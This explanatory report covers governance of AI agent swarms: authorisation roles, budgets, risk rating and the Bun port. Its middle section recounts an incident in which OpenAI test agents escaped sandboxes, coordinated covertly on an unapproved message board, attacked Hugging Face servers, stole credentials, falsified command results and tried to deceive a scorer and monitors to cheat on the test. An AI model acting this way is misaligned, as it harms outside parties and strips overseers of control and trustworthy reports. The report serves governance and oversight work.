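# Operational governance of AI agent swarms: who authorises a deployment, who owns its budget and who answers for it

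## Agent swarms, runs and the people responsible for them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent swarm is a group of agents that work in parallel on a shared task and can divide the work, exchange results or start further agents. Organisations use swarms for jobs too large for one agent, such as searching all of a company's code for security faults or converting hundreds of files from one programming language to another. Operational governance covers the rules an organisation needs on who may authorise a swarm, who pays for it, who may stop it and who answers for what the agents did.

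Companies already have governance rules for employees and contractors, but these rules do not all transfer directly to AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. One difficulty is that an agent may start further agents and give them part of the authority it received from a person. The sequence from person to agent to sub-agents is called the delegation chain, and the agencies add that operators cannot always see all of it.

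### How agents work together

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that makes the model an agent by turning its output into actions, feeding the results back to it and keeping a memory of earlier steps. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run a test, read the error message and change the line again. Agents can handle more varied situations than conventional automation, which follows a fixed plan, but they are somewhat less reliable.

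A single agent that both plans and carries out the work can break down on long, massively parallel tasks, according to *A harness for every task* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The usual remedy is to have an orchestrator divide up the task and sub-agents each do a part of it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind that answers research questions. The orchestrator analyses the question and saves a plan. It then starts several sub-agents and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and the boundaries of its task. Each sub-agent searches separately and returns its findings. The orchestrator then either finishes or starts more sub-agents.

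When early versions of the orchestrator gave sub-agents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some early versions also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Starting too many sub-agents matters more for governance, because it means that an agent rather than a person may decide how many agents a run contains.

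The plan can also be written as a program. In a "dynamic workflow", a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the model writes a script that starts the sub-agents and holds their intermediate results. A person can read the script before it runs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the scale as "dozens to hundreds of agents per run", and *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a third-party guide, gives a maximum of 1,000.

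A swarm differs from one agent used many times in where the results go. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes background sessions that report only to the user, sub-agents that report to the conversation that started them, and teams whose members message each other and can share a task list. Someone who starts twenty background sessions on twenty unrelated questions has used one agent twenty times, and a mistake in one answer stays there unless a person copies it elsewhere. In a swarm, the mistake can spread from agent to agent without a person copying it. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart, while a second agent orders raw materials based on the forecast and a third schedules the factory. Agents tend to accept such input without question, so testing each agent alone does not establish that the group is safe.

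Reid and colleagues use "swarm" only for groups of agents with no central control, while others also use it for groups under an orchestrator. The wider sense is better suited to questions of permission and responsibility, because the organisation has to answer them in both cases.

### Model, deployment and run

A model is the trained system that a developer supplies, often to many customers. A deployment is a model together with the tools, data and permissions that one organisation has attached to it for some purpose. That organisation is the deployer. A run is one execution of a swarm, from launch to stop, with its own purpose, limits and budget.

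The most natural time to seek permission is just before a run, the last point at which a person can review a definite plan. By default, Claude Code shows the planned phases before a workflow starts, and the user can accept, read the script or cancel. But Anthropic also documents settings in which no approval is required. The automatic mode, which Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends for this feature, requires approval only before the first launch and applies it to later ones. Before version 2.1.210, a keyword could start a workflow even if it came from a comment that other software had relayed into the conversation. An organisation that wants a person to approve every run therefore has to put that requirement in place.

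Costs are also easiest to see at the level of the run. Developers charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Anthropic found in 2025 that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. One wasteful weekend would be easy to miss in a yearly figure for the whole deployment, or in separate figures for each agent, since no single agent need look expensive. When an agent stalls and starts again, the run's total also includes the tokens from the failed attempt, which a count of finished work would leave out.

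To assign blame, an investigator needs the record of the particular run, because two runs from identical instructions can go differently. Approval of a deployment in March therefore does not explain what a run did in June. Claude Code saves each run's script to a file, which people can compare with the script of an earlier run. Another reason to assign blame by run is that a run is the smallest unit that starts with a human decision, whereas a script or another agent may launch a sub-agent.

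Where a run begins and ends is partly a matter of choice. One request in Claude Code can turn into several workflows in a row, and a spending limit on each workflow would not limit the total. An authorisation (a recorded decision by a named person or body that a swarm may run within stated limits) should therefore state what counts as the run.

### The Bun port

The best-documented public example of a large supervised swarm is the port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running about 50 workflows over 11 days as the only supervising engineer. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, 16 in each of four workflows.

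Sumner tried the procedure on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. In each group of four agents, one wrote or repaired code, two looked for faults in it and the fourth applied the corrections. He read the output himself and, when something went wrong, changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Model use before the merge cost about $165,000 at list prices. He merged the result after Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all of which the team has since fixed.

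Sumner's account is an insider's, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of its model that was not yet on sale. The estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is his own. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports his figures without checking them. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which includes Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the port is in use, but not its cost or the amount of supervision. In its announcement, Anthropic describes hundreds of agents working on the port in parallel, but Sumner's lower figure is safer because he explains how it adds up.

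A run of 200 agents would be about three times that peak, but still within the range Anthropic gives for a feature it offers on every paid plan.

### Technical controls and policy

A technical control is a limit that software or infrastructure enforces regardless of what the agent decides. In Sumner's account, agents were going to run Bun's tests on a shared machine, and some of those tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner writes that this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap the tests' memory and processor time. Those caps did not limit disk use, and the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

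"Please" refers to the weaker method he had used earlier. Several agents were sharing one copy of the code, and within about two minutes they were running commands that set aside or erased each other's changes. He had the workflow tell them never to use those commands, and the work went on. Agents usually follow such an instruction, but nothing enforces it.

Policy is an organisation's written rules on who may decide what, within which limits and with what record. A company might rule that no swarm may use customer records until a named manager has approved it in writing. That rule binds the staff but does not stop an agent that already has a password for the customer database. A technical control such as a spending cap holds at whatever figure somebody entered, but only a policy settles who may choose that figure. Sometimes a technical control enforces a policy, as when a company forbids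 workflows and its administrators switch them off for everyone in Claude Code's central settings.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer plans to migrate its claims software over a single weekend, using 200 agents for 48 hours. The agents will have write access to the company's source code repository and to a test database. The insurer does not intend the agents to have any contact with customers. It configures and deploys all the agents itself, and it treats the whole weekend as one run, however many scripts the agents execute.

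Write access includes the ability to overwrite and delete. "No intended contact" describes a plan, but whether an agent could email a customer depends on the tools and permissions it receives. Over 48 hours, 200 agents can do up to 9,600 hours of work, far more than any weekend team could read through as it happens.

### Who does what

Seven roles recur in decisions about such a run. The last column gives a sensible default for a run as large as the insurer's.

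| Role | Task | May be the same person as |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Asks for the run and states its purpose | Budget holder, accountable owner |
| Authoriser | Decides whether the run may go ahead, and within which limits | None of the others |
| Budget holder | Commits the money and answers for the spending | Requester, accountable owner |
| Operator | Launches and supervises the run | Accountable owner, if the run is small |
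| Accountable owner | Explains the run and answers for its results | Requester, budget holder |
| Security team | Sets and checks the technical controls | None of the others |
| Model developer | Trains and supplies the model | None of the others; usually an outside company |

At the insurer, the head of claims software could reasonably ask for the migration, pay for it and answer for the result. Combining these roles helps because the person who wants the benefit also bears the cost. But she should not authorise the run, because someone who needs the migration finished by Monday has an incentive to believe the risks are small.

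Sumner makes the same point about code. Authors want their work accepted, which can bias their judgement, so he gave the review to separate agents that saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. But he combined the human roles, and decided on the port, launched the workflows, reviewed the result and merged it himself. That was easier to defend for Bun than it would be for an insurer, because he had written the first version himself, he had a test suite with over a million checks, and the merge was not yet a release.

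The operator and the security team should also be separate. If the run stalls at three on Sunday morning because it lacks a permission, the operator will be tempted to grant it, and someone with less at stake in the deadline should decide. The operator also has to be a team, because nobody can supervise for 48 hours without sleep and a lot can happen at night. Bun's record shows that the agents committed 306 changes to the code between two and three in the morning on 6 May.

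The accountable owner should still be one person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that when several agents share a task, it becomes hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. A group of managers could spend a long time on that question before anyone answered for the outcome. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but do not prescribe which employee should hold which role. Their recommended "separation of duties" applies to agents, for instance by allowing one only to read and another to act. This limits what a single faulty agent can do, but it cannot replace a second person's judgement on whether the run should happen.

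The model developer is not part of the insurer's chain of decisions. It knows how it trained and tested the model, but not what the insurer's test database contains or which passwords the agents will hold, so it lacks the information to authorise the run. With Bun, one company both developed and deployed the model, whereas the insurer's only relationship with the developer is a supply contract.

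## Why technical controls are not enough on their own

Organisations that use software to confine their agents still need to decide who authorises a run and who is on duty. The most detailed public evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which develops the GPT models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had come across warning signs several times in the preceding weeks, and each time people had to decide what the signs meant.

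### The break-in

Two documents published on 26 August 2026 describe the incident in detail. OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for anyone to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents made errors, so their counts are best taken as approximate.

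The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet, but the agents got past this isolation by exploiting flaws in the surrounding software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

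The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test, and no person told them to. OpenAI first said they wanted the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the tasks had no known solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The break-in could not have improved their scores, because most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's scorer checked for.

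### The decisions that came first

When customers use OpenAI's models, programs called classifiers block dangerous hacking requests. Before any agent started, OpenAI decided to leave its deployment safeguards off. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that it did this intentionally because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. This is a good reason, since the test could not measure that ability if the model refused to hack.

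But the same reason does not explain every missing safeguard. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but did not run on these tests. A monitor that only reads and raises an alert would not have lowered any scores. The only explanation in the technical report is that monitoring had historically focused on coding rather than research. Whoever agrees to switch off one safeguard for a run should therefore ask for a separate reason for each other safeguard that will be off.

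While OpenAI was training several research models, agents that had no permission to communicate began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI had given them so that they could install what they needed. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around that time an internal team first saw an agent using the store as a message board, along with instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom the team told, or whether anyone considered halting the training.

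On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity on the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This decision is the most instructive because the technical control had worked. The tool detected the activity and alerted people, who correctly identified where it came from. OpenAI does not say why they made the decision. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that would cause concern elsewhere in the company could look like a sign that the test was going well. The responders also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the package store the day before.

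They found that out on 5 July, after the volume of agent activity had knocked the store out of service. Staff treated the event as a security fault. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and built a new copy. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of agents communicating at all "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". One team had seen the message board in late May and the responders of 27 June had described it, but the information had not reached the people who needed it for their decision.

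On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. The repairs had closed the routes that staff knew about but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others, which the leaders had not yet recognised as a problem. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day. According to OpenAI, the agents first regained internet access at six minutes past midnight. By the end of 8 July they had a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

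The attack ended without OpenAI deciding to stop it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

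Another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about activity on its own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the earlier decisions deserve. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying article uses "should". "Should" is easier to defend, because staff had seen both unapproved communication and unapproved internet access six weeks before the break-in.

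### A group that nobody had approved

In the July tests, OpenAI set up the agents to work separately, each with its own task and no contact with the others. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents became a swarm after launch, without anyone having authorised one.

The group developed a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the rest. Agents working alone could not have done this, so testing one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

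The agents also developed a kind of authorisation among themselves, asking each other to wait, agree or object. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), and the first dropped the idea. The practice was much less effective in other cases. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, and went ahead when none did. OpenAI describes another agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused, but resumed after another agent told it to go. Authority in a delegation chain is supposed to begin with a person, but these agents accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it.

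An authoriser who had reviewed a single agent's task, tools and sandbox before launch would have seen no sign of this. The authorisation therefore has to cover how agents may interact as well as what each may do. It should state whether they may communicate and through which channels, and treat any other contact between them as outside the approval, even if it has done no harm so far. Under such a rule, the sighting in late May would have been enough to halt those training runs until someone had reviewed them again.

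The hypothetical insurer's plan includes some communication, because 200 agents cannot migrate one system without exchanging results. But any place where one agent can write and another can read may become a channel, including the code repository and test database. The insurer would need to decide which uses of these places count as work and which as unapproved coordination.

### Why people have to hold the decisions

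Policy is needed in part because controls fail. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still found previously unknown flaws in it. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that no single control should be considered fully robust and recommends using several independent ones. Extra layers make an escape less likely, but they do not determine what should happen when agents get through all of them in a way the designers did not foresee. A person must have the authority to act at that point.

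People loosen controls or switch them off, often for good reasons. OpenAI could not have measured hacking ability with its classifiers on. It gave the agents a package store because many tasks were impossible without extra software, and many workloads shared the same login for convenience. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Striking that balance means comparing the value of the work with the harm that might follow, which a sandbox cannot do. The hypothetical insurer would face a smaller version of the same choice if a slow approval step threatened its Monday deadline.

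Finally, a person still has to interpret the alerts that a control produces. On 27 June the facts could have fitted either a hacking test behaving as expected or a group of agents operating outside its limits, and somebody had to decide which it was.

The organisation must therefore decide before the run who may set each control, waive it and act on its alerts. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and approve a restart.

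Stopping a run automatically after every serious alert would make the response faster, but people would still have to make judgements before the run and after the stop. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, and such a system might well have ended the run of 27 June, however the on-call staff read the alert. Someone would have to choose the threshold, though. In a hacking test, a sensitive threshold would stop nearly every run, and researchers would soon ask for permission to raise it. After an automatic stop, someone would also have to decide whether to start again, which is the decision that went wrong on 7 July.

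A more serious weakness in the argument is that giving people authority to decide does not ensure that they decide well. The on-call staff of 27 June were asked for a judgement and gave one. They might have reached the same conclusion even if OpenAI had formally given them stop authority the day before. A specific rule would have been more useful, such as one that halts a run after unapproved communication between agents until a named person reapproves the run. A duty to pass on what the late-May team had seen would also have been more useful. The incident therefore supports written criteria and reporting duties at least as strongly as it supports naming a person to decide.

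It is also a single incident, in an unusual setting. Few deployers ask their agents to hack anything, and most will use a commercial model with its safeguards on. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and standing instructions its customers get, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The insurer's risk of a break-in like this one is therefore much lower. But the three steps of the argument do not depend on hacking. Sumner's resource limits, for example, did not stop the machine in the Bun port from crashing.

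### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This seems to suggest that technical controls can be enough, because it implies that what OpenAI lacked was a technical control, which it has now added.

The claim has considerable merit. The alerts staff received were about network activity and failing services, which can have innocent explanations. The agents' reasoning was much less ambiguous. Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that the user had authorised only the test target, and that attacking outside infrastructure was outside the task's scope. An alert that quoted such a passage would have been harder to dismiss than the one of 27 June.

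The agents' attempts to falsify their records probably would not have defeated the monitor either, because a chain-of-thought monitor reads the agents' reasoning, which they showed little interest in disguising. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

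Still, the claim describes a test done after the event. OpenAI says that for its retrospective reviews it had used what the investigation taught it to make the monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. It does not say how much of that improvement went into the monitor it now uses. A monitor will naturally do well on an incident its designers have already studied, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and staff who receive many false pages about hacking tests will learn to discount them.

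The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the new monitor would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The first break-in happened early on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by early on 10 July. By then staff had known about unapproved internet access for six weeks, the on-call team had investigated the message board two weeks before, and responders had found the compromised package store five days before. OpenAI already had more warning than the monitor would have provided, and another alert would have prevented the break-in only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

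OpenAI has paired the monitor with a rule that responders should pause the activity if they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert. The claim is much more convincing for the two together than for the monitor alone. Under the rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it.

### Rules that nothing enforces

People who build and run these systems can counter, with equally good reason, that a written policy restrains nothing unless something enforces it. Sumner made the same point with the remark about "please". The agents at OpenAI also had written instructions to use only one specified weakness to solve each task, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

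Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking these limits, but rarely held back because of it. Of 533 agents on the message board before and during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few declined, and one wrote that it should stay away from activity it recognised as malicious. None reported the attack to a person. The reviewers found only between three and six agents that considered doing so, and some of these wrote that they had no way to reach anyone. An organisation therefore cannot count on agents to report each other.

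The unenforced rule may even have made matters worse, because the threat of inspection gave the agents a motive to hide what they were doing. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not built that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and this was the main reason they went to Hugging Face.

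Speed is another reason to prefer enforcement. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours, much of it overnight, to get from a single compromised machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. A committee that had to approve any action would have met too late. Only a limit already in place, or a person already authorised to stop the run, could have made a difference.

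Written instructions do seem to have some effect on agents. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured came partly from standing instructions to the model, although the experiment combined them with other software and did not isolate their contribution. Sumner's unenforced instruction to his agents in the Bun port also seems to have worked. But instructions only make violations less likely, and a large run creates many more chances for one to occur. If one agent in a thousand ignores a rule, a person using a single agent may never notice, while someone who launches tens of thousands should expect dozens of violations.

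The practitioners' objection is strongest against rules for agents, but many of the rules that OpenAI lacked were for its staff, such as what to do when they see agents communicating or what to check before a restart. People can follow such rules without software enforcing them, though they may forget them or make exceptions under pressure. An organisation can reduce that risk by building the rules into its systems, for example by blocking a restart until a second person approves it, but someone still has to write the rules first.

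### Gaps in OpenAI's account

OpenAI's report gives the least detail about the human decisions. OpenAI writes that the report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. OpenAI does not say what criteria the on-call staff applied on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what that person had been told about the previous six weeks.

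The outside review could not fill these gaps. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The period they examined began on 26 June, so it excluded the sighting in late May. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the reviewers state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

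METR itself has called for broader investigations than this one. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI has published some findings on training, including that agents probed their surroundings more as one of the research model's training runs progressed, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Other critics object to the terms of the review. They want investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, and want the law to require this if companies do not agree to it.

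The chronology of staff decisions therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Its admissions are credible, since a company has little reason to invent missed warnings. The account is less reliable on why the warnings were missed, which is what a deployer trying to avoid the same mistakes would learn most from.

### What each kind of measure can do

A technical control can act as fast as the agents do, at any hour. If the hypothetical insurer blocks all outgoing email from its 200 agents, the block protects customers at three on Sunday morning even if the operator has fallen asleep, which a written rule against contacting customers would not do.

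Policy can cover situations that the designers of the controls did not anticipate or that the controls cannot judge. It can state the run's purpose, so that staff can tell when the agents have begun doing something else. It can name the person who may waive a control, and require staff to tell whoever approves a restart everything they have learned since the last one. Suppose the insurer's agents began leaving each other notes in the test database. They would be using access that the insurer had given them, so no permission or spending cap would stop them, and the migration might go faster. The operator would have a clear reason to halt the run only if the policy already listed unapproved coordination as grounds for doing so.

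## Deciding whether to use a swarm and rating its risk

An authoriser can only judge a request that includes the run's expected benefits and possible damage. The requester should work these out beforehand with the security team, starting with whether the job needs many agents. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering alternatives to agents, including dropping low-value processes.

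### One agent or many

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to an orchestrator, debated each other, or did both. Single agents and groups had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

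On average, the groups did almost as well as single agents, with a relative change of −0.3%, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task set | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best group | Change with the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
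| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. Making a wall means looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it, but the groups split these steps into separate jobs for three agents, two of them redundant. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) likewise reports from earlier research that teams tend to help when the work can proceed in parallel and do harm when its parts are tightly connected. A software migration has both features, because agents can convert many files separately but the files rely on shared data formats.

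Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, which is that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because coordination still takes effort and there is less left to improve. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked on software repair and command-line work. It is only a rough guide, because debating agents did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The researchers call the rule their most robust finding, but a stricter statistical test reduced the link between single-agent success and the number of agents to a "directional" pattern.

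Groups also take more turns to reach an answer. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning and response per task, a group under an orchestrator 27.7, and a group with both an orchestrator and direct messages 44.3. The effect on cost depends on the system. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), several agents cost twice as much per question as one ($0.0193 instead of $0.0095) and took 31% longer. Human evaluators had no clear preference on 22 questions where the answers were of similar length. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025), however, a team of specialised agents used 68% fewer tokens than one general agent. The team completed seven runs without error and the single agent six, but this difference means little with ten trials each.

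Adding an agent to check the work does not always help either. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) describes a test of ranking recommendations in which a single model call scored 0.7197 out of 1. Two debating agents scored 0.7209 at about four times the cost. Adding an evaluator lowered the score to 0.6922, which the paper attributes to criticism of rankings that were already correct. The evaluator had no outside source to check the rankings against, whereas the reviewers in the Bun port worked alongside a large test suite.

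Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. They cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent already failed more than half of its tasks. The groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. The comparison between groups is still useful, because an orchestrator that checks results can catch errors that would otherwise reach the final output.

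### Fair comparisons and deadlines

Some of the published gains from groups of agents come from comparing many answers with one. A fairer comparison lets the single model answer several times and take a majority vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single answer. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them under this fairer comparison. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time.

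*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result with five multi-agent designs. With the same number of thinking tokens as the groups, a single agent matched or beat them unless it could no longer make good use of its context. That exception may well apply to a large migration, because one agent cannot hold a whole claims system in its context.

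Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for the cost of letting agents read each other's answers. Suppose K agents answer in each of T rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the others' latest answers. The tokens this uses would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer combined. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, the result is 20. With 200 agents it is 20,300, and 19,900 of that comes from agents reading each other. A swarm of this size therefore has to limit who reads what, for reasons of cost alone.

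None of these experiments closely resembles the hypothetical insurer's weekend job. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, used models that newer ones have since replaced, and had only 20 software repair tasks for each combination. The experiments mainly compare the quality of results, whereas the insurer wants 200 agents to finish by Monday.

The insurer should therefore examine the deadline as closely as the technology. Its plan allows for 9,600 hours of agent work. In principle, 20 agents could do the same work in 20 days on a separate branch of the code, which keeps their changes apart from the main version. Only the final switch would be left for the weekend, and people could read much more of the output as it appeared. To show that she needs 200 agents, the head of claims software must explain why this would not work.

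### Five features to rate

If the job does need a swarm, the assessor next rates what the run could damage. The six agencies tell organisations to classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The assessor cannot list every action that 200 agents might take, but can check five features of the run before launch.

- Data touched. The rating should cover everything the agents' permissions allow them to read, even if the task does not require it. A test database of made-up claims carries little risk, while one copied from real claims may contain medical details.
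- Reversibility. The insurer can restore overwritten code from a backup, provided that the agents cannot reach the backup. It cannot take back an email or a leaked file.
- Reach outside the organisation. This includes indirect routes, such as the package store in OpenAI's tests.
- Freedom to start sub-agents. Without a limit, nobody knows in advance how many agents will hold the original permissions.
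- Shared channels. At the insurer, these include the code repository and the test database.

The assessor starts with the worst rating among data, reversibility and outside reach, since these determine how much harm a single act can do. The assessor then raises that rating by one level if the agents can freely start sub-agents or share channels, because either can turn one agent's error into many. This works better than averaging all five ratings, which would be misleading because a ban on sub-agents does not make up for a leak of medical records.

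### How groups of agents fail

An assessor also needs to know which failures to look for. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared with government support, describes six failure modes for agents controlled by one organisation. One of these, a cascading reliability failure, begins with one agent's mistake, such as the misread bar chart described earlier, and grows as other agents build on it.

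Communication failures can happen even when every agent does its job correctly. In one of the report's invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid describes a substation as "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. Another agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean the substation is repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. The extra demand causes a second blackout.

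Agents may also fail to anticipate each other, which the report calls deficient theory of mind. For example, one retail agent orders extra stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, so the goods arrive after customers have lost interest. Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents have conflicting goals. In the report's example, one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to save cash. When the second starts requiring a manager's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. An organisation that relies on approval thresholds should expect order splitting even if none of its agents has malfunctioned.

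Monoculture collapse and conformity bias both produce false agreement. In a monoculture, agents that run on the same model share its blind spots, so five fraud detectors can all miss the same new fraud and report high confidence, even if they never communicate. Conformity bias occurs when agents accept and repeat claims that other agents have made. Keeping agents from seeing each other's answers until they have finished reduces conformity, but it does not correct a shared blind spot. Using several models may help with that, although Reid and colleagues warn that different models often have similar designs and overlapping training data. If the hypothetical insurer uses one model both to write code and to review it, the reviewing agents may miss the writing agents' errors.

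### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more potential harm than the last:

1. simulations of simplified situations
2. tests in a realistic but isolated sandbox
3. a small pilot in real use, with extra supervision
4. full deployment with monitoring.

If a result contradicts the earlier ones, the testers should find out why before going on. They should also cause problems deliberately, for instance by adding a faulty agent or cutting off access to a tool, because rare failures may not appear during normal operation.

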